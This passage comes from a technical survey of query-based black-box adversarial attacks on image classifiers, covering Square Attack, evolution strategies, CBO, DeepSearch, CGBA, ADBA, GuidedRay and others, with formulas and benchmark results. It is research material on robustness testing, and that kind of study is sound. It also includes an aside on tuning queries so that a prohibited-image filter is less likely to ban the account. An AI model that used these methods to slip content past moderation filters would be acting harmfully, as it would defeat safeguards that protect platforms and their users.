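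4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with smaller squares as the queries accumulate, until T errs or the queries run out.

Values that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stop at its edge.

The square's size depends on p, the share of the image's pixels it covers. For an image w pixels wide and high, the side is the whole number nearest to √(p × w²). With a limit of 10,000 queries, p starts at 5% and halves eight times. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and 5% of them is about 2,509. The square root of that is about 50.1, so the first squares are 50 pixels wide.

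| Queries used | Share p | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

For other query limits, the attacker rescales the halving times in proportion.

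The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer passes small filters over the image. A change affects a filter most when it fills the filter's whole window. If the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 windows, while a 3 by 12 strip contains 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, the shape closest to a square contains the most windows.

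### What a small square can and cannot do

As Square Attack's squares shrink, they change fewer pixels but can move each one just as far. Late in the search, a square three pixels wide can land anywhere in the image and switch its pixels from one edge of the budget to the other, a move of 0.5 when δ = 0.25. In Contract and Conquer with t = 0.99, no pixel value can move by more than 0.0335 per round after 200 failed rounds. Square Attack can therefore still reverse an early choice at any pixel, while a contracted region may rule that out.

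The trial changes get smaller in ℓ2 distance as the squares shrink. With δ = 0.05, switching every value inside a square changes the image by 8.7 if the square is 50 pixels wide and by 0.5 if it is three pixels wide.

The attack can still get stuck because it keeps only improvements. Suppose the margin is 0.30, and switching a certain 25-by-25-pixel patch would lower it to 0.10, but switching any small part of the patch would raise it to 0.31. The attack can't build up the patch from 3-by-3 squares because it would reject each one. A 25-by-25 square could make the whole change in one query, but the schedule uses that size for only 150 queries, and there are 320,000 combinations of position and colour.

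Square Attack doesn't meet Solis and Wets's condition for global search, even though its region never contracts, because each late trial can reach only images that differ from the current one by a single small square. The attack also never tries the interior of the ball, since it sets every pixel value to one edge of its budget or the other. Andriushchenko and colleagues accept this because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie at those edges.

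### The convergence result

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a random search of this general kind reaches a nearly flat point of the loss. Write g for the loss, s for a random trial change, γ for its scale and n for the number of trials. The proof assumes that:

- The gradient of g changes gradually, at a rate of at most L, and the search has no budget to respect.
- The trial changes average out to zero, and their average squared length is at most Cγ².
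- For every direction v, the average size of the product s · v is at least cγ‖v‖, so the trials explore every direction to some extent.

If γ = a/√n for some constant a, the smallest expected gradient length during the search is at most

(2 / (ac√n)) × (g(start) − expected g(end) + a²CL/2).

Four times as many trials roughly halve this bound. As with direct search, a nearly flat point need not be an adversarial example.

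The third assumption fails for the squares the attack uses. If the direction v is a checkerboard of +1 and −1, every 2 by 2 square covers two of each, so a uniform change to the square has an inner product of zero with v. (The formula Andriushchenko and colleagues print for their counterexample gives 2 instead of 0, but the checkerboard is a valid counterexample.) The assumption holds if the attacker draws a separate sign for every pixel, but that version needs about twice as many queries.

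Even for that version, the theorem also requires γ to shrink towards zero as the number of trials grows. But a square always contains at least one pixel and always adds or subtracts 2δ before projection, so the bound can't become arbitrarily small for real squares.

### Which design choices matter

The experiments, published in 2020, are better evidence for the attack than the theorem is. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the attack's parts on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a normally trained ResNet-50 as the target and δ = 0.05. Every version succeeded on every picture that the network had classified correctly, but the versions needed different numbers of queries.

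| Shape of the change | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
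| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square and giving them the same sign saved far more queries than the stripes did, although the stripes more than halved the median number of queries.

The starting size mattered less. With starting shares from 1.25% to 40% (squares 25 to 142 pixels wide), the average stayed below 140 queries and the median below 20. But the experiments did not vary the halving times, so they don't show whether the squares should shrink sooner or later. Half of the successful attacks finished within 11 queries, about when the first halving takes place, so these easy pictures provide little evidence about the rest of the schedule.

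The later sizes matter more when the attack is harder. These are the main results for Square Attack, with averages and medians over successful attacks only:

| Attack | Target | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, δ = 0.05 | VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Untargeted, δ = 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| Untargeted, δ = 0.05 | Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
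| Untargeted, δ = 4/255 | Inception v3 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |
| Targeted, δ = 0.05 | Inception v3 | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

The limit was 10,000 queries for the untargeted attacks and 100,000 for the targeted one. A median of 1 means the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the pictures. In the untargeted tests with δ = 0.05, SignHunter, which had the next-lowest average, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries.

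### Learning when to shrink

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaced the fixed schedule with two neural networks, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons. One chooses the size of the next square, and the other sets the probability of each of the eight possible colours (two signs for each of three channels). The square's position is still chosen uniformly at random.

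The size network has two inputs, the number of queries used and a running measure R of recent success. After trial k, the measure becomes

R_k = γR_(k−1) + (1 − γ) × r_k / 0.25,

where r_k is 1 if the trial improved the loss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how slowly old results fade. R is therefore about 1 when a quarter of recent trials have helped. The colour network uses a similar measure for each colour, and every colour keeps a minimum chance.

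Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks using the gradients of a single CIFAR-10 model, an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They used 1,000 images and attacks of 1,000 queries, and rewarded each square for its immediate effect on the loss. An attacker can then use the trained networks against other models without access to those models' gradients.

The learned squares shrink more slowly when many trials succeed, which makes sense because frequent success at the current size suggests that coarse changes can still help. In principle the squares can also grow again if R rises, which the fixed schedule doesn't allow. The colour network learned to choose black and white more often, each about 18% of the time instead of 12.5%.

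Yatsura and colleagues tested 16 robust CIFAR-10 models with δ = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a stronger attack lowers it more. For each model, they measured the improvement over the better of two hand-set schedules. One was the original schedule, and the other was a version from AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests.

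| Query limit | Average extra fall in robust accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 points | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 points | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 points | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 points | −0.1 to 1.0 |

On one of these models, Yatsura and colleagues tested the two networks separately. At 500 queries, the learned sizes accounted for the whole gain. At 5,000, the learned sizes with random colours gave a robust accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 67.5% for the original schedule. A better schedule therefore helps most when queries are scarce, and an attacker with thousands of queries can make up for a poor one.

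The learned rules also worked on ImageNet, but less consistently. In targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, they failed on 12.1% of pictures, compared with 34.4% for the original schedule. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, they did better than the original schedule at 500 queries but slightly worse at 2,500, where they failed on 2.6% of pictures and the original schedule failed on 2.3%.

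### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy draws trial points around a centre and uses the results to adjust the centre and spread of later trials. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another But More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, applied several of these strategies to adversarial attacks. They divided the image into square tiles, changed all the pixels in a tile together, and wrote each change as δ tanh(v). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, v can take any value without the change exceeding the budget.

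The simplest version, the (1+1)-ES, keeps only one point m, so it isn't yet a population method. Each round tries

m′ = m + σX,

where X is random and σ is the spread. If the loss is no higher at m′, the attacker moves there and doubles σ. Otherwise the attacker stays at m and divides σ by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Four failures cancel one success, so σ falls over time only if fewer than one in five trials succeed. Ten failures in a row reduce it to 18% of its earlier value, and three successes then more than restore it.

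The distribution of X also helps the search escape. Meunier and colleagues used a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than the normal distribution. If σ has fallen to 0.1, each coordinate still has a 6% chance of moving by more than 1, while with normal noise that chance is practically zero.

Long moves are especially useful with tanh because the edge of the budget corresponds to an infinite v. A tile at v = 3 uses 99.5% of its budget in one direction, and at v = 2 it still uses 96%. It has to reach about −3 to use as much in the other direction. A small spread can therefore keep a tile near one edge, whereas even the smallest square in Square Attack can switch it to the opposite edge in one query.

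CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, uses a population. In each round, the attacker draws a group of points from a normal distribution, ranks them by loss, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones. The distribution then stretches in directions that have recently improved the loss. Its overall spread grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they tend to cancel out. Describing the distribution's full shape requires a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of variables, so Meunier and colleagues also tested a version that stores only a separate spread for each variable.

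### Particles that drift towards a weighted average

In consensus-based optimisation, or CBO, the spread comes from the distances between the search points themselves. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested it on targets that return scores. The attacker keeps a group of points, called particles, and computes their weighted average c. A particle z with loss f(z) has weight exp(−αf(z)), so particles with a low loss count for more, and a larger α strengthens the preference. Each particle then moves according to

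new z = z − a(z − c) + b(z − c)ξ.

The number a sets the drift towards c, b sets the strength of the noise, and ξ is a random number drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution. The attacker projects the result back into the budget.

Suppose three particles differ in one pixel, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1 in units of the budget and losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. With α = 10, their weighted average is 0.90. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, the particle at 0 drifts to 0.45 and receives noise of typical size 0.63. The particle at 1, which has the lowest loss, drifts to 0.95 and receives noise of typical size 0.07. Particles therefore explore more widely the farther they are from the average.

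The noise slows the group's collapse. If c stayed fixed, each round would multiply the average squared distance from c by (1 − a)² + b². In the example this factor is 0.74, so the average would take 16 rounds to fall to 1% of its starting value. Without noise, the factor would be 0.25 and the same fall would take four rounds.

But the delay can end too soon. Once all the particles have the same value for a pixel, their distance from the average at that pixel is zero, so the noise is also zero and the value can never change again. Projection can make the values exactly equal by putting every particle at the same edge of the budget for that pixel. The attack is still allowed to search the whole ball, but the particles can no longer reach the part where that pixel has a different value.

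Roith and colleagues compared CBO with two methods that use noise of a fixed size. One is the natural evolution strategy (NES), which estimates a gradient by averaging random directions weighted by the loss. The other is consensus hopping, which moves the whole group to the weighted average and scatters it again. Roith and colleagues proved that both methods approximate gradient steps when the loss is smooth and the number of samples is infinite. The two methods performed almost identically in most of the experiments.

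CBO did well on the easier tasks. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, all three methods always succeeded, but CBO needed 494 queries on average, while the other two needed about 1,830. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, CBO needed 250 queries and NES needed 1,044.

CBO did worst in a harder test, where the attacker built each change from wave patterns and had an ℓ2 budget of 3. With ResNet-50 as the target, CBO succeeded on 33.7% of ImageNet pictures, while NES succeeded on 91.8%. CBO's success rate rose to 77.0% when Roith and colleagues replaced its noise with changes to one wave pattern at a time and made the size of those changes independent of the distance from the average. Because they changed two things at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of vanishing noise, but it is consistent with the group settling too early.

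### What it costs to avoid settling early

The table compares attacks on Inception v3 with δ = 0.05. The untargeted attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries and the targeted ones 100,000.

| Method | Untargeted success rate | Average queries | Targeted success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 100% | 4,584 |
| (1+1)-ES with Cauchy noise | 97.3% | 510 | 83.2% | 9,789 |
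| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 100% | 6,662 |
| NES | 98.4% | 1,388 | 98.3% | 10,164 |
| CBO | 98.5% | 417 | 96.5% | 14,478 |

The figures come from three papers that used different samples of images, and the averages leave out failed attacks, so small differences mean little. The results also depend on the loss. Meunier and colleagues raised the untargeted success rate of the (1+1)-ES to 98.8% and cut its average to 347 queries by using a loss based on the gap between class probabilities.

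A larger population seems to be worth the extra queries mainly on hard tasks. In untargeted attacks, the (1+1)-ES needed a median of 63 queries and CMA-ES 259, because the (1+1)-ES can move its single point after every query, while CMA-ES has to evaluate a whole group first. In targeted attacks, the (1+1)-ES failed on about one picture in six and CMA-ES on none.

CBO saves queries by re-evaluating only 10 of its 50 particles in each round, but some runs still need very many queries. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, CBO had a lower median than NES (3,730 queries against 5,305) but a higher average (6,321 against 5,931). Roith and colleagues cannot fully explain its poor targeted results, though pixel values that freeze early could contribute.

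Each Square Attack trial takes little work, but once the squares are small, the most reliable way to escape a poor solution is to restart with large ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this against a robust network for handwritten digits, and reduced its accuracy to 88.25% with up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image. CBO reached 88.53% with the same total of a million queries, divided into five runs with limits between 10,000 and 400,000. Few attackers of a commercial model could make that many queries per image.

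Enlarging the spread after a success takes no extra queries, but a label-only attack such as Contract and Conquer can't do it. It could instead shrink its changes the way Square Attack does, by reducing the number of pixel values that may differ from the last candidate after each failure and letting each of those move across the full budget. Any pixel could then still reach either edge of the budget. But the published deadlines would no longer apply, because they rely on a shrinking ℓ∞ distance, and a single pixel that crosses the budget makes that distance 2δ. A new proof would have to use the total change over all pixels.

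## Shrinking towards the original input after a first success

Once an attacker finds an input at distance d from x that T misclassifies, inputs farther than d from x are no longer useful. The attacker can cut the search region to the ball of radius d around x and look for something closer, as Contract and Conquer does when it restarts with a lower δ. Because each new ball is centred on x, it contains every adversarial example closer than the one already found. Contracting around a failed candidate may exclude some of them.

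A smaller ball can still cut off the route to a closer example. Suppose an image has two pixels, x is (0, 0), and distances are ℓ∞. T misclassifies only the inputs in a narrow corridor that runs from (0.6, 0) out to (0.8, 0), down to (0.8, −0.8), across to (0, −0.8) and back in to (0, −0.3). The attacker starts at (0.6, 0) and moves in small steps, keeping only misclassified inputs. To reach (0, −0.3), the attacker would first have to move out to a distance of 0.8, which is outside the smaller ball. A large random jump within the ball could still reach that point.

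### Binary search, and the crossing it can miss

The cheapest way to get closer is to move straight towards x. The attacker keeps two points on the line, one that T classifies correctly (at first x itself) and one that T misclassifies, and queries the midpoint. The midpoint then replaces whichever of the two points has the same result. Each query halves the gap, so narrowing a gap of D to a precision of τ takes

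⌈log₂(D/τ)⌉ queries.

Narrowing a gap of 1 to 0.001 takes ten queries, and narrowing it to a millionth takes ten more. Narrowing a gap of 0.25 to one step between colour values takes six.

Binary search always converges to a point where T's prediction changes, but that point may not be the nearest one. Suppose the line has length 1, and T misclassifies points between 0.3 and 0.4 and again from 0.7 to 1. The first query, at 0.5, returns the correct class, so the search continues between 0.5 and 1. The next queries are at 0.75 (wrong), 0.625 (correct) and 0.6875 (correct), and the search converges to 0.7. The first query excluded the nearer errors, so searching more precisely would not find them. If those errors had been between 0.45 and 0.55, the first query would have hit them and the search would have converged to 0.45.

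Nine evenly spaced queries would find any stretch of errors at least 0.1 long, but a stretch of 0.01 could require 99. Few attackers have enough queries to do that for every line. But the missed errors at 0.3 are still inside the new ball of radius 0.7, so a later search can find them.

### DeepSearch: bisect, then search the smaller ball

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) alternates between bisecting the distance to the original input and searching the ball that remains. It treats T's scores as roughly linear within the budget, tests whether each block of pixels should go to the upper or lower edge, and combines the better choices. The result is a corner of the ball, with every value at one edge or the other.

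After the first success, the refinement repeats three steps:

1. Keep the example's pattern of ups and downs, and bisect for the smallest distance d′ at which that pattern still fools T.
2. Choose a new starting point in the ball of radius d′, such as the scaled-down example.
3. Search that ball for another adversarial example. If there is one, return to step 1 with it. Otherwise stop and keep the scaled-down example.

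Suppose an image has two pixels. Raising both pixels fools T at distances as small as 0.05, while raising the first and lowering the second fools it at distances as small as 0.03. If the attacker initially finds the pattern that raises both, bisection stops at 0.05. Searching the smaller ball can then find the other pattern, and bisecting again reaches 0.03. If T's scores were exactly linear, the best pattern in the large ball would also be best in every smaller one, and one bisection would be enough.

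The refinement stops after a single failed search or when the queries run out. A failed search uses many queries. With the 4 by 4 blocks that Zhang and colleagues start with on CIFAR-10, one pass over the image takes 192 queries.

The table compares DeepSearch with the parsimonious attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, with δ = 8/255. The parsimonious attack also searches the corners of the ball but doesn't refine its result. Distances are mean ℓ∞ distances, given as a percentage of the image's largest pixel value. SVHN is a collection of house-number digits.

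| Target | DeepSearch | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, normal training | 1.89% | 4.59% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 3.35% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 1.64% | 3.36% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 2.48% | 3.45% |
| ImageNet, normal training | 1.50% | 3.16% |

DeepSearch's distances are less than half as large on the normally trained networks and about 30% smaller on the others, with success rates at least as high. But its reported query counts, such as an average of 247 on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, leave out refinement queries, so the table doesn't show how many queries the shorter distances required. The results also don't separate the effects of bisection and repeated searches. In the experiments, every new search started from the same pattern, with all pixels lowered, instead of from the scaled-down example.

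DeepSearch's advantage in distance nearly disappears against an attack that estimates gradients with NES. That attack succeeded on only 52.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, with a mean distance of 1.24%, compared with 1.2% for DeepSearch on the same images.

### Shrinking a ball in a generator's space

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) shrink a ball around a compressed description of x, which is a short list of numbers. They train a generator network to turn such lists into realistic images and an inverter to turn images back into lists. For handwritten digits, each list has 64 numbers. The attacker changes the list for x at random, generates images from the results and queries T on them, which needs to return only a label. Distance is the ℓ2 distance between lists, so the attack does not limit how much the pixels change.

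The simpler method searches outwards in thin rings and stops at the first ring in which T's output changes. The faster method, hybrid shrinking search, starts with distances from 0 to r and has two phases.

In the first phase, the attacker samples the whole range. If T's answer changes for any sample, r becomes the distance from the original input to the closest such sample, and the lower limit returns to 0. If no sample changes the answer, the lower limit moves halfway towards r, so the next batch covers the outer half more densely. The phase ends when the range is narrower than a set width, such as 0.01. After a success at 1.6, that takes eight failed batches in a row.

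The second phase searches a ring 0.01 wide just inside r. After a success, r shrinks to the distance of the closest new example, and after a failure, the ring moves inwards by 0.01. The search stops after a fixed number of failures in a row or when it reaches the centre.

Unlike shrinking a ball after a success, raising the lower limit temporarily excludes closer adversarial examples. The second phase recovers only some of them. If it stops after 20 failures in a row, it searches only 0.2 inwards from the last success, and the attacker will have sampled the closer region only sparsely. The initial range must also be wide enough to contain an adversarial example, because the search starts without one.

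Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search is about four times as fast as the outward search and finds similar examples. On 100 digits, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Their outward search on images uses 5,000 samples per ring, so it needs about 800,000 queries to reach a distance of 1.61. A search that used a quarter as many would still need about 200,000, far more than most attackers can make.

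A short distance in the generator's space also doesn't guarantee that the true class stays the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes can turn one digit into another, in which case T's new answer may be correct.

### Dividing queries between direction and distance

Label-only attacks use some queries to choose a direction from x and others to measure how far in that direction T starts to err. Measuring the distance precisely takes only ten or twenty queries.

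Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced HopSkipJump, a common baseline, in 2019. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues describe its main steps in *CGBA*. The attacker starts at a point on the decision boundary and queries T at many small random shifts from it. To estimate the direction that leads straight into the misclassified region, the attacker adds the shifts that leave T wrong and subtracts those that make it right. The attacker steps in that direction, then uses binary search between the new point and x to find a boundary point, ideally one closer to x than the last.

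Most of the queries are used for the estimate. CGBA, which uses the same kind of estimate, takes 30√t samples in round t, which is 30 in the first round and 300 in the hundredth. At that rate, 1,000 queries are enough for at most 13 rounds and 20,000 for fewer than 100, even before counting the binary searches.

Some other attacks search outwards from x along the estimated direction. Reza and colleagues point out that this line can miss a narrow misclassified region. CGBA instead searches a semicircle whose diameter is the line from x to the current boundary point, in the plane that contains the estimated direction. If the current boundary point is at distance D from x, a point on the semicircle at an angle ψ from the diameter is at distance D cos ψ. With D = 10, an angle of 30° gives a distance of 8.7 and 60° gives 5. No point on the semicircle is farther from x than the current boundary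 point. Because the search starts from a known boundary point, it can always end at a boundary point.

CGBA first tries angles of 45°, 67.5° and so on, each closer to x, until T classifies the point correctly. It then bisects the arc between that point and the current point. If the misclassified region is narrow, the semicircle may leave it early, so the search ends far from the best point. A variant, CGBA-H, tries progressively smaller angles until it finds a misclassified point, then uses binary search from there straight towards x.

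Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. It was fairly flat in the untargeted ones, but the targeted ones had sharply curved boundaries and narrow regions. The results on 1,000 ImageNet pictures or pairs of pictures fit this explanation. These are the median ℓ2 distances with ResNet-50 as the target:

| Attack | Untargeted, 5,000 queries | Targeted, 5,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
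|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.76 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| CGBA | 1.44 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 1.51 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

In targeted attacks, CGBA was worse than HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries and better at 20,000. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary looks flatter from x once the attacker has found a closer point.

The starting direction also affects how far the first boundary point is from x. With one random picture of the target class, the distance was about 85 and finding the point took about 20 queries. Choosing the best of 50 pictures reduced the distance by more than 30 but took about 110 queries. Fifty full binary searches would have taken about 1,000 queries, so the attacker evidently doesn't measure every direction precisely.

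### Comparing directions without measuring them

An attacker can tell which of two directions is better by finding one distance at which T errs in one direction but not in the other, without measuring the exact distance for either. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues) bases an attack on this idea, mainly for the untargeted setting with an ℓ∞ budget.

A direction in ADBA is a pattern of ups and downs, one for each pixel value. The attacker makes two new patterns, each by reversing a different block of the current best pattern, and tests both at the best distance so far. If T classifies both correctly, the attacker rejects them after two queries. If both fool T, the attacker tries a smaller distance, and continues until only one pattern fools T.

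Suppose the best distance so far is 0.4, and T starts to err at 0.25 along the first new pattern and at 0.15 along the second. The attacker tests both patterns at 0.4, where both fool T, and then at 0.2, where only the second does, so it chooses the second after four queries. Measuring both distances to within 0.001, the precision that the label-only attack RayS uses, would take 18 queries.

The best distance to test is one that separates the two patterns as often as possible. If each pattern independently has a chance a of fooling T at the test distance, exactly one of them does so with probability

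2a(1 − a).

This probability is highest, at 1/2, when a = 1/2, so the attacker should test at the median of the likely boundary distances. This takes an average of two tests, or four queries, since each test uses two. A version called ADBA-md uses this rule. In practice, the two patterns differ in only two blocks, so their boundaries are probably related, which makes them harder to separate.

Saving these queries also means that the true distance can rise from one round to the next, although the recorded distance never does. After the comparison above, the attacker records 0.2 for a pattern that actually fools T from 0.15. In the next round, a pattern that starts to fool T at 0.17 can replace it, because 0.17 is below the recorded 0.2. Wang and colleagues skip the extra check because they found in preliminary tests that it doubled the number of queries for little improvement. The attack stops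 once the recorded distance is within δ, so it isn't designed to find the closest adversarial example.

### When one answer costs more than the other

Bisecting at the midpoint is best when only the number of queries matters, but sometimes their results matter too. For example, an attacker testing a filter for prohibited images might lose an account after submitting too many images that the filter recognises. The attacker should then query nearer the misclassified end of the line, where the filter is less likely to recognise the image.

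Suppose the correct answer costs c times as much as the wrong one, and the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between x, at 0, and the misclassified input, at 1. The best place to query is the value q that satisfies

q + q^c = 1.

With c = 1, q is 1/2, the usual midpoint. With c = 10, q is about 0.835, so T is wrong 83.5% of the time, and each wrong answer removes only 16.5% of the range. Narrowing the range to 0.001 then takes about 15 queries on average instead of ten, but only two or three of them are expensive instead of five. The total cost falls from about 55 to 38, counting each cheap query as 1.

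HopSkipJump and CGBA would gain less from this, because most of their queries test random shifts around the boundary, and about half of those get the answer the attacker wants to avoid. Comparing directions has a related problem, since T classifies the input correctly whenever a new direction fails.

### Getting close quickly, then refining

Boundary estimates are a poor use of the first few hundred queries if the attacker is still far from x. Swaminathan and Akgün designed TEA, a targeted attack from May 2025, for this stage. It starts from an image of the target class and blends it towards x, but mostly preserves the starting image's edges, on the theory that outlines keep T's output in the target class. The attack first blends the whole image, then works on random patches where the two images still differ most. It stops after 25 patches in a row bring no improvement.

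Across four ImageNet networks, TEA cut the starting distance by 60% after an average of 251 queries. The next fastest attack, AHA, which learns from its earlier queries, needed 845. Against ResNet-50, TEA's median ℓ2 distance fell from 73.2 after 100 queries to 48.8 after 400, but then only to 45.6 after 602. A distance of 45.6 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.12, so the adversarial image still needs a lot of refinement.

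Swaminathan and Akgün hand over to CGBA-H at that point. These are the median distances with and without the TEA start:

| Queries | ResNet-50: CGBA-H | ResNet-50: TEA, then CGBA-H | ViT: CGBA-H | ViT: TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 38.5 |
| 5,000 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| 20,000 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The head start is large at 1,000 queries and almost gone at 20,000. On ViT, a vision transformer, the combined attack was slightly behind by then. Swaminathan and Akgün note that CGBA-H doesn't explore again once it is stuck in a narrow region, so getting close quickly may sometimes leave it stuck in a worse one. The differences at 20,000 queries are small, though, and could be due to chance, since both attacks involve randomness.

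### Finding a usable direction first

In targeted attacks that use only up-and-down patterns, many directions don't reach the target class at any distance. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) treats finding a usable direction and reducing its radius as separate tasks.

The attacker starts with at least one picture of the target class, called a reference, and alters it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. The direction is whether each value goes up or down from x to the altered picture. If x is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and the altered picture is (0.90, 0.10, 0.40), the direction is up, down, down. GuidedRay tests the direction with one query, moving every value of x by the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures, here 0.33. If T returns the target class, the attacker keeps the direction and uses binary search to reduce its radius. Otherwise,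 the attacker alters the reference again.

A rejected direction might work at another radius, but checking would use queries. After finding a usable direction, GuidedRay reverses smaller and smaller blocks of the pattern, a method from RayS, and keeps each reversal that reduces the radius.

Yuan and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset with one reference each. The budget was 0.03 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. The second column shows how often GuidedRay found a usable direction within 10,000 queries, and the other columns show success rates within the budget after 5,000 queries.

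| Dataset | Usable direction found | GuidedRay success | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.2% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 42.0% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

On ImageNet, the two GuidedRay figures are almost the same, so nearly every attack that found a direction also reduced its radius enough. Better refinement could therefore add very little, but more references help a lot, and using 30 per target class raised the success rate to 77.4%. Refinement matters more on CIFAR-10, where the success rate fell from 81.0% to 69.5% when Yuan and colleagues replaced it with random block reversals.

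They report that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet references. This is hard to reconcile with another experiment, in which only 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at any of 200 radii. Clipping is one possible explanation. In the three-value example, the second value would fall to −0.13, which is outside the range allowed in an image. The 200-radius experiment clipped such values to the permitted range, but the published formula for the one-query test doesn't. If the code doesn't either, some accepted directions may not work with valid images.

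Separating the two tasks helps much less in untargeted attacks, where usable directions are easier to find. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images and RayS on 93.4%.

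## What the query comparisons show

Chistyakova and Pautov tested Contract and Conquer on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, against a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B (a vision transformer), with the target returning either labels or scores. In each of these eight settings, they attacked 100 test images that the target classified correctly, using a contraction factor of 0.99. They allowed up to 500 queries per image, or 300 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack found an adversarial example for every image.

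### Results with labels only

The label-only rivals included HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and GeoDA, which treats the decision boundary as locally flat. On ViT-B, Chistyakova and Pautov added PAR and AdvViT, both designed for transformers. These are the results for Contract and Conquer and its closest rivals:

| Dataset and target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Mean ℓ∞ distance | Mean ℓ2 distance |
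|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Contract and Conquer | 100% | 488 | 0.153 | 35.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GeoDA | 100% | 525 | 0.180 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 100% | 500 | 0.539 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | Contract and Conquer | 100% | 489 | 0.165 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | GeoDA | 100% | 540 | 0.190 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | PAR | 100% | 322 | 0.889 | 38.8 |
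| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Contract and Conquer | 100% | 291 | 0.061 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GeoDA | 96% | 301 | 0.071 | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 100% | 300 | 0.174 | 2.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | Contract and Conquer | 100% | 490 | 0.070 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | GeoDA | 94% | 604 | 0.071 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | PAR | 100% | 282 | 0.645 | 20.5 |

Contract and Conquer had the smallest mean ℓ∞ distance in all four settings, but GeoDA's was always close. Distances vary a lot between images, so the gaps in a sample of 100 could be partly due to chance. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the gap of 0.027 is about 2.2 times its standard error. In the other three settings, the gap is less than twice its standard error, and on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B the two attacks are practically tied. Comparing the attacks image by image would be more precise, but the published results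 give only averages.

Contract and Conquer reached clearly smaller ℓ2 distances than the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump on both ImageNet targets and on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, where its mean was 21.6 against HopSkipJump's 40.2. The two were almost equal on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50. PAR did better than Contract and Conquer in both ViT-B settings and used 34% and 43% fewer queries.

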